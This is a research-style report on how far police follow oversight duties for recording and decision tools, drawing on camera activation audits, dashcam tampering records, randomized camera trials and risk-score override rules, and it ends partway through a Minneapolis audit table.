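# Do human oversight rules hold in practice? Evidence from police technology trials

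## The rules, the tools and how compliance is measured

Human oversight rules in policing are duties that a police force gives its staff when it adopts a recording device or an automated tool. An officer must switch the camera on, a sergeant must watch some of the footage, and a detective must closely examine the faces a search program returns before treating any of them as a suspect. These rules are based on the assumption that staff will take these steps, and do so well enough to matter. Designers of AI safeguards make the same assumption when they put a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, or can stop, what an automated system proposes. Police forces have worked under such rules for years, so their records can be used to test the assumption.

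The most familiar tools are cameras. A dashboard camera sits in the patrol car. The Durham Police Department treats front and rear cameras, a microphone and the car's computer software as one in-car system. A body-worn camera sits on the officer's uniform and, in most forces, records only after the officer activates it. American departments bought body-worn cameras in large numbers after a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. By 2016, roughly 80% of large US police agencies had them, according to *Body-Worn Cameras* (2021), an assessment by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy research group. The other tools are facial recognition, risk scores and AI-drafted reports, and each comes with its own duties.

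### Activation, review and override

An activation rule tells an officer when to switch on a recording device. The New York City Police Department's current policy, *Body Worn Cameras* (2026), requires officers to start the camera before engaging in "police action". The term includes answering a call for service, stopping a vehicle and canvassing witnesses, but not friendly conversation with residents.

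A review rule requires a person to examine a recording, a match or a draft, either before anyone relies on it or afterwards as a check. In facial recognition, for example, a detective asks a specialist to search a picture of an unknown face, the probe image, against arrest and parole photographs. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the faces that might match. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) requires the specialist to visually compare each candidate's features with the probe image, including hairline, scars and tattoos. Other specialists review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. Even an approved match is only a lead, and the detective must find corroborating evidence before making an arrest.

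A newer review rule covers AI-drafted police reports, in which a generative model turns the sound or video from an officer's camera into a first version of the report. California's Senate Bill 524 requires the officer to sign the final version. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, the officer affirms by signing that they have reviewed the contents and found the facts true. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists two further duties for the police agency. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and it must maintain an audit trail, an automatic record of who used the system and which footage went into it. The retained draft is useful for measurement because anyone with access can compare it with the signed report and see what the officer changed.

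An override rule lets or requires a person to depart from a tool's output when the evidence points the other way. It usually concerns a risk score, a tool's estimate of how likely future harm is, which often reaches the officer as a level such as low or high. Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2021), in *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*, describe how the version of that time worked. The officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weights of the risk factors present:

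score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each *a* is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and each *w* is the weight of that factor. The weights are odds ratios, which the designers calculated using 6,613 cases from 2015. Each is the odds of renewed violence within six months when the factor was present, divided by the odds when it was absent. The designers then used their own expertise to set cut-off points that divide the totals into five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines what protection the victim gets and how soon the police must interview her again, which is within 72 hours for "extreme" and within 60 days for "low".

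VioGén recommends a risk level, and the police decide which to assign. Officers may raise the automatic score, according to the Eticas Foundation's outside audit of the system, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) has since changed the protocol. In England and Wales, guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police, gives the officer at the scene a questionnaire about domestic abuse but leaves the level of risk to that officer's professional judgement from the start.

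### Discretion and automation bias

Each of these rules sets how much discretion officers keep, meaning how free they are to decide case by case whether to take a step. While New York was still piloting cameras, the police department's inspector general called the extent of this discretion a question central to every camera program (OIG-NYPD, *Body-Worn Cameras in NYC*, 2015).

Loose wording also makes compliance hard to judge. The camera policy in Kansas City, Missouri, told officers not to record, or to "use caution", in places where people expect privacy. According to the Kansas City Office of the City Auditor's *Police Body-Worn Camera Use Generally Follows Policy, Some Opportunities for Improvement* (2022), police managers could not tell auditors what using caution would involve, so nobody can count breaches of that clause. The same policy handles discretion better when officers stop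 recording early. They can still choose to stop, but they must explain why on the recording, which gives auditors an explanation to check for.

Officers can also have discretion and never use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Under this definition, an officer who agrees with a correct score shows no bias, and one who has only the score to go on can hardly be said to ignore contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats the bias as a philosophical problem about people who work with decision-support systems, in both high-risk and low-risk settings. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this tendency.

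### Taken, taken properly, and to what effect

A compliance rate is how often officers took a required step, as a share of the times it was required. Reports on police technology often use this one figure to answer three separate questions: whether officers took the step, whether they took it properly, and whether it changed the outcome.

A camera recording may begin halfway through an argument, and even a complete one may make no difference to how the officer behaved or how a complaint ended. Philadelphia's police oversight commission measures some of these things separately in its audits. CPOC (2024) counts activations, then checks whether each video is complete or partial, whether other officers visible in it were also recording, and whether officers tagged it correctly. Tags determine how long the system keeps a video, so a wrong one can lead to early deletion.

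The gap between carrying out a step and achieving its purpose is wider for review rules, because review happens mostly in somebody's head. An effective check finds errors and changes what happens, but the record of a check may be no more than a signature or a log entry. New York's supervision of camera footage generates many such records. Sergeants review and document a sample of videos each month, a lieutenant reviews the documents, an executive officer reviews them again, another officer certifies that the review took place, and a central unit at the NYPD logs the files for completeness. All of these records could be in order even if the sergeant had let the videos play and noticed nothing.

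Financial auditors have long dealt with this difficulty. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the American regulator of company auditors, warns that auditors may fail to recognise misstatements in the documents they examine, even if they check every item. It also allows that a payment lacking a required approval may still be proper. So knowing whether a check was done is not enough to establish whether there was an error.

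Having a person confirm a face match may not work as a check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that the software is often more accurate than people and that its errors fall on the difficult cases, where a human reviewer may be unable to correct them. The share of errors that reviewers catch would settle the question, but calculating it requires knowing which results were wrong.

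### What trials can show

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign officers or shifts to work with or without cameras, then compare complaints, use of force, arrests and similar outcomes. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute differences between the groups to the cameras. This method is the most informative of all the methods about outcomes.

A body-worn camera trial measures the effect of issuing cameras, and an officer can leave an issued camera off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a running camera would prevent 20 of every 100 complaints, and that officers switch it on in half of the encounters that matter. The trial would then find about 10 fewer complaints per 100. *Linking body worn camera activation with complaints* (Martain, Harinam and Ariel, 2021) attributes the disagreement between camera trials largely to differences in officers' compliance. The Council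 on Criminal Justice says more cautiously that inconsistent use may explain the uneven results.

When poor compliance dilutes a trial's results, reanalyzing only the places where officers complied can mislead. Compliance wasn't randomly assigned, so those places may differ from the rest in supervision or morale, the kind of difference randomization was meant to remove. Trials are also poor at showing why an outcome changed. If complaints fall, officers may have become more polite, or residents may have become reluctant to complain about an encounter that is on film.

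### What device logs can show

Every recording has metadata showing who made it, when it began and how long it ran. Dispatch systems separately record which officers went to which job. An analyst can match the two to find jobs that should have a recording but don't, without watching any footage.

Matching camera records to dispatch records takes judgement at every step. For *Managing Body-Worn Cameras* (2022), the Auditor-General's office in the Australian state of Victoria obtained about 228,000 camera records and as many dispatch records for March 2021. The auditors excluded types of job with no contact that officers would have to record, and allowed for the delay between dispatch, arrival and the officer's later update of the file. They then drew 140 jobs at random, split them into 308 records, one for each officer who attended, and checked the apparent matches by hand. Splitting the jobs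 by officer matters because if three officers attend a burglary and only two record, the job has video but the third officer has broken the rule.

Martain and colleagues warn against calculating a compliance rate by dividing camera activations by attendances at dispatched incidents. For Queensland in 2018, they had 1,716,615 activations and 2,074,881 attendances. But officers also record encounters that they start themselves, and several cameras may run at a single incident, so extra recordings of some encounters hide missing recordings of others.

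Forces also differ in which calls they count. The Tempe Police Department, in Arizona, now uses an automated report that checks for videos only on priority 1 and 2 calls. The Kansas City auditors sampled dispatches of every priority, including officer-initiated activity. The two cities' rates therefore cover different duties and are not directly comparable.

A log also can't show why a recording is missing. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* gives three possible reasons: the officer forgot to turn the camera on, chose not to record, or had no time. Martain and colleagues add faulty equipment and officers who do not know how to work it. All five look the same in a log, which makes it hard to explain why officers under the same rule use their cameras at very different rates.

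### What auditors can show, and why the denominator matters

Auditors and inspectors review the recordings and paperwork, so they can assess quality, which a log doesn't show. Their findings depend heavily on which records they sample from. The PCAOB standard gives the example of an auditor who samples a company's recorded sales and so will not discover unrecorded ones. To find those, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents.

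In an invented example, officers must record 100 encounters. Videos exist for 70 of them, and 50 of those videos start on time. An auditor who checks only existing videos will find that 50 of 70, or 71%, start on time. But the rule applied to all 100 encounters, so the true rate is 50%. A larger sample of videos would not correct the error, because it still could not include the 30 missing recordings.

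The error can also make a force look more compliant when it records less. Suppose the 20 officers who started late had never pressed the button. The auditor would have only the 50 punctual videos and would report that 100% started on time, although the force had less footage. If the late videos were kept and 20 of the 30 missing encounters were also recorded late, the force would be recording more, but the auditor's figure would fall from 71% to 56%.

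Careful auditors work from two lists, one of existing videos and one of dispatches or calls for service. In Kansas City, auditors watched 98 videos to see whether each covered the whole event, and separately checked 698 randomly chosen dispatches to see whether a video existed. State law restricted which videos they could watch, so the 98 were too few to represent the whole force, but the 698 supported an estimate for all 102,569 dispatches in the two months studied. In Colorado, the City of Aurora's *APD Body Worn Camera Compliance Part 1* reviewed 100 videos, one per officer. This covers officers evenly but leaves out any who never recorded. A separate test of whether videos existed included 20 randomly chosen calls for service.

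The NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025), an audit by New York City's chief financial officer, measures missing footage as a percentage of emergency dispatches, and late starts and early stops as a percentage of the videos on file. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully added. In the police department's own monthly inspection, each sergeant picks five videos that officers made the month before, so the sergeants' worksheets can't show incidents that officers should have recorded but didn't. A central unit does report such incidents.

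### What experiments can show

The denominator problem is harder for override rules. Officers should override a risk score when it is wrong, so the denominator is the number of wrong scores, which no file lists. If officers hardly ever change the risk level, the tool may be very accurate or the officers may be deferring to it. Later events do not settle the question. When police protect a woman whom the tool rated at high risk and nothing further happens to her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

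Experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with a known answer. Researchers can show officers a probe image and several candidate faces, and attach a high confidence figure to one at random. If officers pick a face more often when it has the figure, the figure is influencing them, because the face itself hasn't changed. Researchers can also plant errors in a draft report and count how many the reader corrects.

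Experiments with planted errors are less realistic than field studies. The participants know they are being studied, no suspect faces arrest, and planted errors may be far more common than errors in ordinary work, which keeps people alert. Where the participants are students or members of the public, it is also unclear whether trained officers would do better. A good experiment can establish that a confidence figure can sway a reviewer, but only field records could show how often it does so in a working police unit.

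## Do officers switch their cameras on?

Officers record most of the encounters their rules cover in some places, and about a quarter in others. Rates vary even more between officers in the same department. The problem predates body-worn cameras. In the 2010s, many dashboard cameras in Chicago and Los Angeles patrol cars recorded poor sound or none, partly because someone had disabled the equipment.

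### Dashboard cameras without sound

On October 20, 2014, the Chicago police officer Jason Van Dyke shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. Five police vehicles at the scene had dashboard cameras, but only two captured video and none recorded sound. The department later reviewed its 850 dashboard systems, found that 80% recorded no audio, and blamed "operator error or in some cases intentional destruction" (Konkol and Biasco, *80 Percent of Chicago Police Dashcams Don't Properly Record Audio*, 2015).

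Another possible cause was a gap in repair coverage, as the city's extended warranty on the cameras had expired in September 2012 and the mayor did not sign a new repair contract until December 2014. Konkol and Biasco (2016), in *Chicago Police Hid Mics, Destroyed Dashcams To Block Audio, Records Show*, reviewed more than 1,800 maintenance logs and found that officers had left microphones in glove boxes and pulled out batteries. Between September 2014 and July 2015, technicians reported 90 cases in which a car had no microphones at all. On 30 occasions, technicians found that officers had not activated the audio or had "intentionally defeated" it.

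Those 30 cases are the most direct evidence of intent, but they lump sabotage together with failing to press a button. Rice (2016), in *Chicago Police Records Shed Light On The Causes Of Dashcam Malfunctions*, noted that mechanical faults were somewhat more widespread than misuse in the maintenance records. Still, officers could evidently fix part of the problem themselves. A police spokesman told Konkol and Biasco that end-of-shift video uploads had risen by more than 70% after the interim superintendent reprimanded some officers and supervisors and suspended others for up to three days. The spokesman did not say how many of those videos had sound.

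The evidence of tampering is stronger in Los Angeles. Dashboard cameras there started automatically with the car's emergency lights and siren, so those recordings did not depend on officers switching the cameras on. The sound was easier to interfere with, because it travelled from a transmitter on the officer's belt to an antenna in the car. In the summer of 2013, a supervisor in the Southeast Division noticed that some antennas were missing. An inspection found that 72 of the division's roughly 160 antennas were gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officers tampered with in-car recording equipment, records show* (2014). Removing an antenna cut the microphone's range by as much as a third.

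Commanders did not investigate who was responsible for the missing antennas, because several shifts used each car and they thought an investigation would fail. Instead, they ordered officers to document at the start and end of every shift that both antennas were in place, and supervisors made unannounced checks. Only one more antenna disappeared after that. But the order did not cover the transmitters officers wore on their belts, and a follow-up audit in March 2014 found dozens of them missing or damaged. Officers did not reliably obey the order either, so the LAPD Office of the Inspector General recommended that the division's commanders make them inspect the antennas.

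### How often officers record

An officer can usually avoid making a body-worn camera recording by not switching the camera on. In *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras*, Lawrence, McClure and colleagues (2019) followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, through their first six months with cameras in 2015. Individual officers' average activation rates ranged from 0% to 72%. The group's average rose from 3% to 54% over the period, which looks like officers forming a habit.

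In Phoenix, Arizona, 149 officers who wore cameras during a randomized trial showed a similar spread, recording between 0% and 88% of their calls for service. Officers who start recording may not keep it up. When researchers grouped these officers by how their rates changed over time, they found three patterns: some recorded less and less, some improved and then fell back, and some improved until their gains tapered off.

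Activation rates across a whole department can also be low. *To activate, or not to activate* (Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence, 2024) covers 1,052 officers in Milwaukee and more than a million "officer-events", which count each officer at an event separately. Officers activated their cameras in 41.5% of calls for service and 44.1% of activities they began themselves. Some of these events involved little direct contact with the public and may not be covered by an activation rule, so the figures are not compliance rates.

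Auditors get closer to measuring compliance when they first identify which incidents required a recording. Philadelphia's oversight commission did this in four police districts that work under the same directive, using random samples of incident reports from early 2025.

| District | Incidents sampled | Required incidents with any footage | Videos covering the whole encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | Vehicle stops, January | 88% | 61% |
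| 18th | All types, February | 62% | 87% |
| 15th | All types, March | 73% | 92% |
| 22nd | All types, April and June | 28% | 91% |

In the 22nd District, officers recorded 23 of the 83 incidents (28%) they were required to record. The auditors had added a second month because they found so few recordings in the first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Police officers in North Philadelphia's 22nd District failed to record nearly three-quarters* (2026). With 83 incidents, the sampling error is about ten percentage points in either direction, far too little to account for the gap with the other districts. A police spokesman said that the district is busy and makes tens of thousands of recordings a year. The workload may explain some of the lapses, but a district can make many recordings and still have a low compliance rate.

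The 24th District's 88% counts a stop as recorded if any officer there made a video, so it overstates how often individual officers recorded. The Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025) also found that 127 of the 179 officers with cameras at the stops recorded them. Of the 119 videos, 54% met all the main requirements, including covering the whole incident. That is about 64 such videos from 179 officers who should each have made one, or roughly 36%.

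Counting officers can also make compliance look better than it was. In the 18th District, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025) found that 90% of officers who had to record did so for at least part of the incident, but this figure seems to cover only officers at incidents that somebody recorded. About 25 of the 66 incidents had no footage, and each must have involved at least one officer who should have recorded. Since the sample contained only 62 videos, the rate for officers across all 66 incidents could not have been higher than about 71%.

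Other police forces do better. *Performance Audit* (Atlanta City Auditor's Office, 2025) found video for 88% of dispatched calls in 2024, up from 33% in an audit published in 2018. Some of the improvement came from extending cameras to all the department's zones and buying a model that can start by itself. Officers had started and stopped recording properly in 79% of the videos the auditors sampled. If those videos were typical of dispatched calls, about 69% of calls had a properly timed recording.

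In the Australian state of Victoria, at least one of the two attending officers failed to record in 16.4% of the incidents that required it in March 2021, and neither recorded in just under 10%, according to iTnews' *Victoria Police not always activating body-cams where required*. Some agencies can't produce a figure. In Oregon, Deschutes County's audit *Body-Worn and In-Car Camera Program* could not verify whether sheriff's deputies consistently recorded when they should.

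### When officers use serious force

A recording matters most when police shoot or seriously injure someone. The Los Angeles Police Department's Office of the Inspector General examined 53 such cases, 33 of them police shootings. According to its *Archived OIG Reports*, these were all the cases of this kind that the civilian Police Commission decided in the year ending June 8, 2021. The incidents happened earlier.

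Of the 262 officers substantially involved, 218 had body-worn cameras and a duty to activate them. The Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* reported that seven of them never did and 41 did so late without justification, which together make up the 22% in the headline. HeySoCal's *Nearly 20% of LAPD bodycam usage 'inconsistent' with policy* gives a more favorable figure from the same review: 96.3% of officers either activated their cameras or had a good reason not to.

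Los Angeles body-worn cameras can capture the start of an encounter even if the officer activates them late, because a camera that is powered on continuously records a two-minute loop and saves it on activation. In the force cases, however, 51 recordings lacked the full two minutes, 50 of them because the officer had not kept the camera powered on. Thirty-three of those officers were in the field, where department policy required them to leave the power on.

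The Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) found the same weakness in Philadelphia's 15th District. Only 57% of recordings there began properly from standby, when a camera is powered on and ready to record. Some officers patrolled with their cameras completely off, which the commission's analyst said made it harder to record incidents that escalate quickly.

Missing video also hinders complaint investigations. The Human Rights Commission in Suffolk County, New York, examined 268 complaint cases over 12 months. Officers failed to activate cameras during 83 incidents it reviewed, according to Newsday. Commission officials could not agree with internal investigators' findings that complaints were unsubstantiated when video or audio was missing. These cases are a poor guide to how often officers record in general, because disputed encounters are more likely to lead to complaints.

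### Why officers don't record

Officers may fail to record because they forget, choose not to or have no time, according to Police Chief Magazine. These explanations look the same in a single log entry but would produce different patterns across many cases.

Lack of time is probably not the main reason officers leave cameras off. If it were, they would miss violent incidents most often, but they record these more than most others. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of program evaluations, describes a 2013 pilot in Phoenix in which officers activated cameras in 39% of incidents involving violent offenses, 26.5% of those involving property crime and 6.5% of traffic offenses. In Anaheim, the odds of activation for other categories of event were between 0.148 and 0.663 times the odds for violent crimes. If officers recorded 60% of violent crimes, for example, these ratios would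 mean that they recorded about 50% of events in the most-recorded other category and 18% in the least-recorded.

Officers get some warning when a dispatcher reports a violent crime, so these figures don't rule out that officers lack time to switch on their cameras when a routine encounter suddenly turns dangerous. The Los Angeles force cases may include such encounters. But many of the Philadelphia incidents without footage happened during calmer work. In the 18th District, the most common were security checks, such as visits to bars, stores and public transit. In the 22nd District, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) found that the most common were "investigate premises" calls, which include minor disturbances but also domestic incidents and reports of armed people.

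Forgetting may explain the early improvement in Anaheim. Joseph Giacalone, a retired New York police sergeant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that switching on a camera at a chaotic scene is "just not a natural thing". It is a weaker explanation for recordings that end early, because the officer has to act to stop them. In the 24th District, 33 videos ended early, and the officer stated a reason, as the rules require, in only two of them. Some officers may have thought the encounter was over, but they still decided to stop recording.

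Much of the non-recording may happen simply because officers decide that an encounter isn't worth filming. In Milwaukee, officers were more likely to have switched on the camera when an event ended in an advisement, a citation, a detention or an arrest. They could not have known the outcome when they arrived, so some probably waited to see whether the encounter became serious. Waiting defeats one purpose of an activation rule, which is to capture how an encounter began.

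It is much harder to measure how often officers choose not to record in order to hide misconduct. Critics of the early programs feared that officers would leave cameras off when they expected to use force. The high recording rates for violent crime suggest that this is not a general habit, but it could still happen in a small number of encounters, including the ones that matter most. Atlanta's auditors wrote that late starts and early stops "could either be a mistake or an intentional effort to hide wrongdoing", according to *Audit* (2025), an Atlanta Journal-Constitution article.

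### Officers, units and rules

Officers' personal characteristics do not consistently predict whether they switch their cameras on. In the Phoenix study of 149 officers, demographics, assignments and performance measures had only a limited relationship with activation. In Montreal, however, *Activate Compliance* (Boivin, Poirier and D'Elia, 2022) found that officers' experience and gender were related to activation, as was the type of encounter.

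In the Montreal study, officers differed in whether they recorded, even under a strict and detailed written policy. The study covers a ten-month pilot in 2016 and 2017 and examines only situations in which the policy required a recording. The differences therefore can't arise merely because some officers had more encounters that they were free to leave unrecorded. Each officer appears in the data many times, and the statistical model separates characteristics of the situation from those of the officer.

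An officer's unit may also matter. An internal Los Angeles audit covered a range of camera duties, from checking equipment to uploading video. Compliance was above 90% in three of the city's four geographic bureaus and 77% in the fourth, according to LAist's *LAPD audit finds overall strong compliance with body, dash cams*. Philadelphia's districts differ even more. Supervision or the mix of calls could produce such differences. In a Brazilian trial, camera use increased when officers' supervisors wore cameras too, which suggests that a supervisor's example or presence has some effect.

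The activation rule also affects how often officers record. When Phoenix began requiring officers to activate cameras on the way to a scene rather than after arriving, the share of incidents recorded rose from about 40% to 73% (Hahne 2022, *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation*). But few departments left the decision entirely to the officer. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, the Justice Department office that funds many American camera programs, reviewed the policies of agencies that won grants in 2015 and 2016, and every policy made activation mandatory for some types of encounter. Lawrence and colleagues observed that officers who broke such rules typically faced no official consequences, so a mandatory rule could still leave them considerable discretion in practice.

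### Discretion and force in ten trials

Across ten randomized trials, cameras made no difference on average to police use of force, but force fell in some places and rose in others. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force*, argued that officers' control over the camera explained this variation.

The trials involved 2,122 patrol officers in eight police departments. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned shifts to be with or without cameras, 4,915 shifts in total. On camera shifts, officers had to start recording every encounter with the public as soon as they got out of the car, and to tell people that they were recording. The protocol allowed a few exceptions, such as meetings with informants. On the other shifts, officers were not supposed to wear cameras.

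The researchers identified breaches from departments' reports that officers had been deciding for themselves when to record, and from the cameras' metadata. They counted a no-camera shift as a breach if it had at least one minute of footage. They also counted a camera shift with no footage, since an officer was unlikely to work a whole shift without meeting a member of the public. They then divided the sites into three groups and compared the use of force on camera and no-camera shifts.

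| Sites | On camera shifts | On no-camera shifts | Force on camera shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Officers followed the protocol | Officers followed the protocol | 37% lower |
| 3 | Officers chose when to record | Officers followed the protocol | 71% higher |
| 4 | Officers chose when to record | Officers chose when to record | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract puts four sites in the middle group, which would make eleven in total, but the main text and the list of sites both put three there.

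Ariel and colleagues planned this analysis in advance, so they are less likely to have searched through many groupings for a striking result. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two groups do not overlap. The researchers also randomly assigned cameras to shifts, so the comparison within each site is a fair test of the cameras as that site used them. But they did not randomize compliance, so the sites that followed the protocol may also have had closer supervision or better training.

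The two groups that matter most have only three sites each, so there is little chance of separating these influences. The group that followed the protocol is even smaller than it appears, because two of its sites had only 22 and 23 frontline officers. Together those two sites made 580 arrests during the trials, compared with 2,591 at the third. They are also listed with the same population, number of shifts and officer-hours, so they may well have been two parts of one police force.

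The metadata test for camera shifts was also lenient. It caught an officer who recorded nothing all day, but an officer who filmed one encounter and skipped the next ten would have passed. For two of the high-compliance sites, the researchers relied on reading daily logs manually. "High compliance" therefore can't mean that they verified that every encounter was recorded.

The increase in force is difficult to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers who have a choice tend to switch on the camera when a situation is already escalating. This would explain why recorded encounters involve more force than unrecorded ones, but not why camera shifts had more force overall than no-camera shifts, because that comparison includes unrecorded encounters. They also suggest that switching on a camera in a tense moment provokes people. This could explain the overall increase, but the trials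 did not test it directly.

Ariel and colleagues measured force by dividing the number of force incidents that officers reported by the number of arrests. This rate would rise if officers with cameras reported force more fully, even if they used force no more often. It would also rise if cameras made them less willing to arrest people. The researchers assumed that reporting errors were equally common on both kinds of shift. They recommend that officers record every encounter and announce at the start that they are recording. Since the protocol combined continuous recording with a spoken warning, the trials can't show how much of the lower force at the compliant sites came from each.

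### What the Phoenix and Washington trials add

A trial in Phoenix had much better data on activation. Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020), in *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, studied 436 officers and used camera metadata to determine whether the camera was on during each incident. This let them estimate the effect of activating a camera separately from the effect of issuing one.

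Simply comparing recorded incidents with unrecorded ones would be misleading, because officers are more likely to record serious incidents. The researchers used instrumental-variable analysis, which relies on the assignment of cameras rather than on officers' decisions to activate them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of activation = (outcome with assigned cameras − outcome without) ÷ (activation rate with assigned cameras − activation rate without)

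Low activation shrinks the measured effect, and dividing by the activation rate corrects for this. With cameras on in half of encounters, a drop of 10 complaints per 100 becomes an estimated drop of 20. The researchers used a more elaborate model that accounted for the type of incident. The method assumes that an assigned camera affects the outcome only when it is recording, which would be wrong if people behave differently when they see a camera that is off.

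In Phoenix, assigning officers a camera had no detectable effect by itself on arrests or complaints. Activating the camera was associated with fewer complaints, more arrests and more use of force. Ariel and colleagues found less use of force where officers followed the protocol, but more where officers chose when to record. Phoenix officers also had that choice in practice, since they could leave an assigned camera off.

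The assignment in Phoenix was not fully random, however. According to CrimeSolutions, the researchers first asked 144 randomly chosen officers to wear cameras, and only 47 agreed. The department then required 35 other randomly chosen officers to wear them, so more than half of the camera wearers were volunteers. The researchers adjusted for this, but an adjustment can't fully replace random assignment if volunteers police differently. There is some sign that they do, because the volunteers' recorded incidents were more likely than the comparison officers' to be ones the officer had started, whereas the full analysis found the reverse.

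A low activation rate also magnifies random error in estimates of the cameras' effect. In the earlier Phoenix pilot, officers recorded only about 32% of incidents. Dividing the difference between the areas compared by 0.32, to estimate the effect of using a camera, makes both the difference and any random error in it about three times larger. This is a reason for caution about the pilot's most striking result, a 96% reduction in complaints when officers used their cameras. The pilot also compared two patrol areas that the researchers had not chosen at random.

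In the largest of these trials, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras or not (*Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, 2017). The trial ran from June 2015 to December 2016 and included officers up to the rank of sergeant in seven police districts, according to CrimeSolutions. The published version, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), reports very small and statistically insignificant effects on use of force and complaints.

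How much the Washington result counts against cameras depends on whether officers used them. If they recorded nearly everything, Washington is a large example of high compliance with no reduction in force, which weakens the argument from the ten trials. If they often left cameras off, poor compliance may have hidden a real effect. Yokum and colleagues wrote that they had "no indication that non-adherence was a widespread problem". This is weaker evidence than the Phoenix researchers had, because they matched camera records to individual incidents. Techdirt's *Oversight Board Report On DC Police Cameras Contradicts Earlier Report's Claims* (2017) cited police oversight board findings that seemed to contradict some of the trial report's assertions.

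Uneven activation probably doesn't explain all the disagreement between trials. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review of 30 studies, found that cameras reduced complaints by 16.6% on average. This effect varied little between the 22 studies that measured it, while effects on force varied widely. Differences in activation should have made both vary. The Phoenix trial gives little support to the alternative explanation that a visible camera discourages complaints even when it is off, since assigning a camera there had no detectable effect on complaints unless the officer activated it.

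## Earlier and automatic triggers for recording

Departments have tried two ways to rely less on each officer's decision about when to record. One is to require officers to start recording at an earlier, clearer moment, usually when a dispatcher sends them to a call. The other is to have cameras start automatically at certain events, such as when an officer draws a gun or switches on the emergency lights.

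### The Phoenix rule change

The largest study of earlier activation, *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Katz and Huff, 2022), analyzed 146,601 incidents in Phoenix between May 2017 and November 2018, all involving officers assigned to wear cameras. At first, officers had to start recording on contact with a member of the public. In August 2017, the department announced that, starting in February 2018, they would have to record from when they were sent to a call. Officers recorded 40% of incidents under the old rule and 73% under the new one.

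Such a change should help, because an officer driving to a call usually has time to press a button, and being sent to the call is a consistent reminder to do so. The officer also no longer has to judge whether a conversation has become an encounter that needs recording. Stops that officers begin themselves are harder, because there is no dispatch to remind them. Over the whole study, officers recorded about 75% of violent and property-related incidents, but only 60% of stops and other types of call.

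A much larger figure also circulated. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), the new policy increased activation by 295% after it took effect. The activation rate can't have risen by that much, since a 295% increase on 40% would be 158% of incidents. The figure makes sense as a change in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

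odds under the old rule = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

odds under the new rule = 0.73 ÷ 0.27 = 2.70

The second figure is about four times the first, an increase of roughly 306%. The rate itself rose by 33 percentage points, or about four fifths. The published figure of 295% would be expected to differ slightly from 306% if it came from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences. Katz and Huff's models account for the incident, the officer and the neighborhood together, and results from models of a yes-or-no outcome are commonly reported as odds.

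In the publicized figures, nearly all the improvement seems to have come before officers had to comply with the new rule. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance gives an increase of 315% after the announcement, when the old rule was still in force. Treating both publicized increases as changes in odds from a starting rate of 40% gives activation rates of about 73% after the announcement and 72% after the rule took effect. Officers may have started early because they knew the rule was coming, or because supervisors began to pay attention. Something unrelated to the rule may also have changed that August.

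The study compares one department before and after a change, so it can't separate these possibilities, and its authors say the findings should not be considered causal. The early gains in Anaheim suggest that officers can also improve with practice alone.

Charles Katz, who co-wrote the study, later told Hahne that Phoenix officers were activating their cameras about 90% of the time. By then, the department had made other changes besides when officers had to start recording. Phoenix Police Department's *Body-Worn Video Technology* (2019), an operations order, requires supervisors to inspect at least one video from each officer every week. It also lets officers depart from the activation rule if doing so is in the department's best interest and they can justify it in a report.

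Even when officers usually activate their cameras, many recordings start late. Cronkite News' *Phoenix police show violent encounters between officers and civilians in edited videos* (2025) reported that since 2021 an officer had failed to activate a camera in one of every 25 interactions in which police injured or killed someone. It also found that, of 95 edited videos the department had released about serious incidents, nearly 30% contained silent stretches because officers had not started recording before they arrived.

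### The same change in Minneapolis

Minneapolis began requiring officers to turn on their body-worn cameras earlier after a police shooting. On July 15, 2017, Officer Mohamed Noor shot and killed Justine Ruszczyk Damond, who had called 911 to report a possible assault. Neither Noor nor his partner had turned on his camera. From July 29, officers had to start recording before the situations listed in the policy rather than during them.

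The city's auditors were already examining the camera program, so they could compare samples from before and after. The results below come from the City of Minneapolis's *Minneapolis Police Department Mobile and Body Worn Video Recording Equipment Program Audit* (2017).

| What auditors found | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatches with no recording | 35% | 29% |
| Use-of-force events with no recording | 26% | 7% |
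| Videos that missed the start of the incident | 16% | 9% |
| Videos that stopped before the event ended | 22% | 12% |
| Videos without the full 30 seconds before activation | 15% | 22% |

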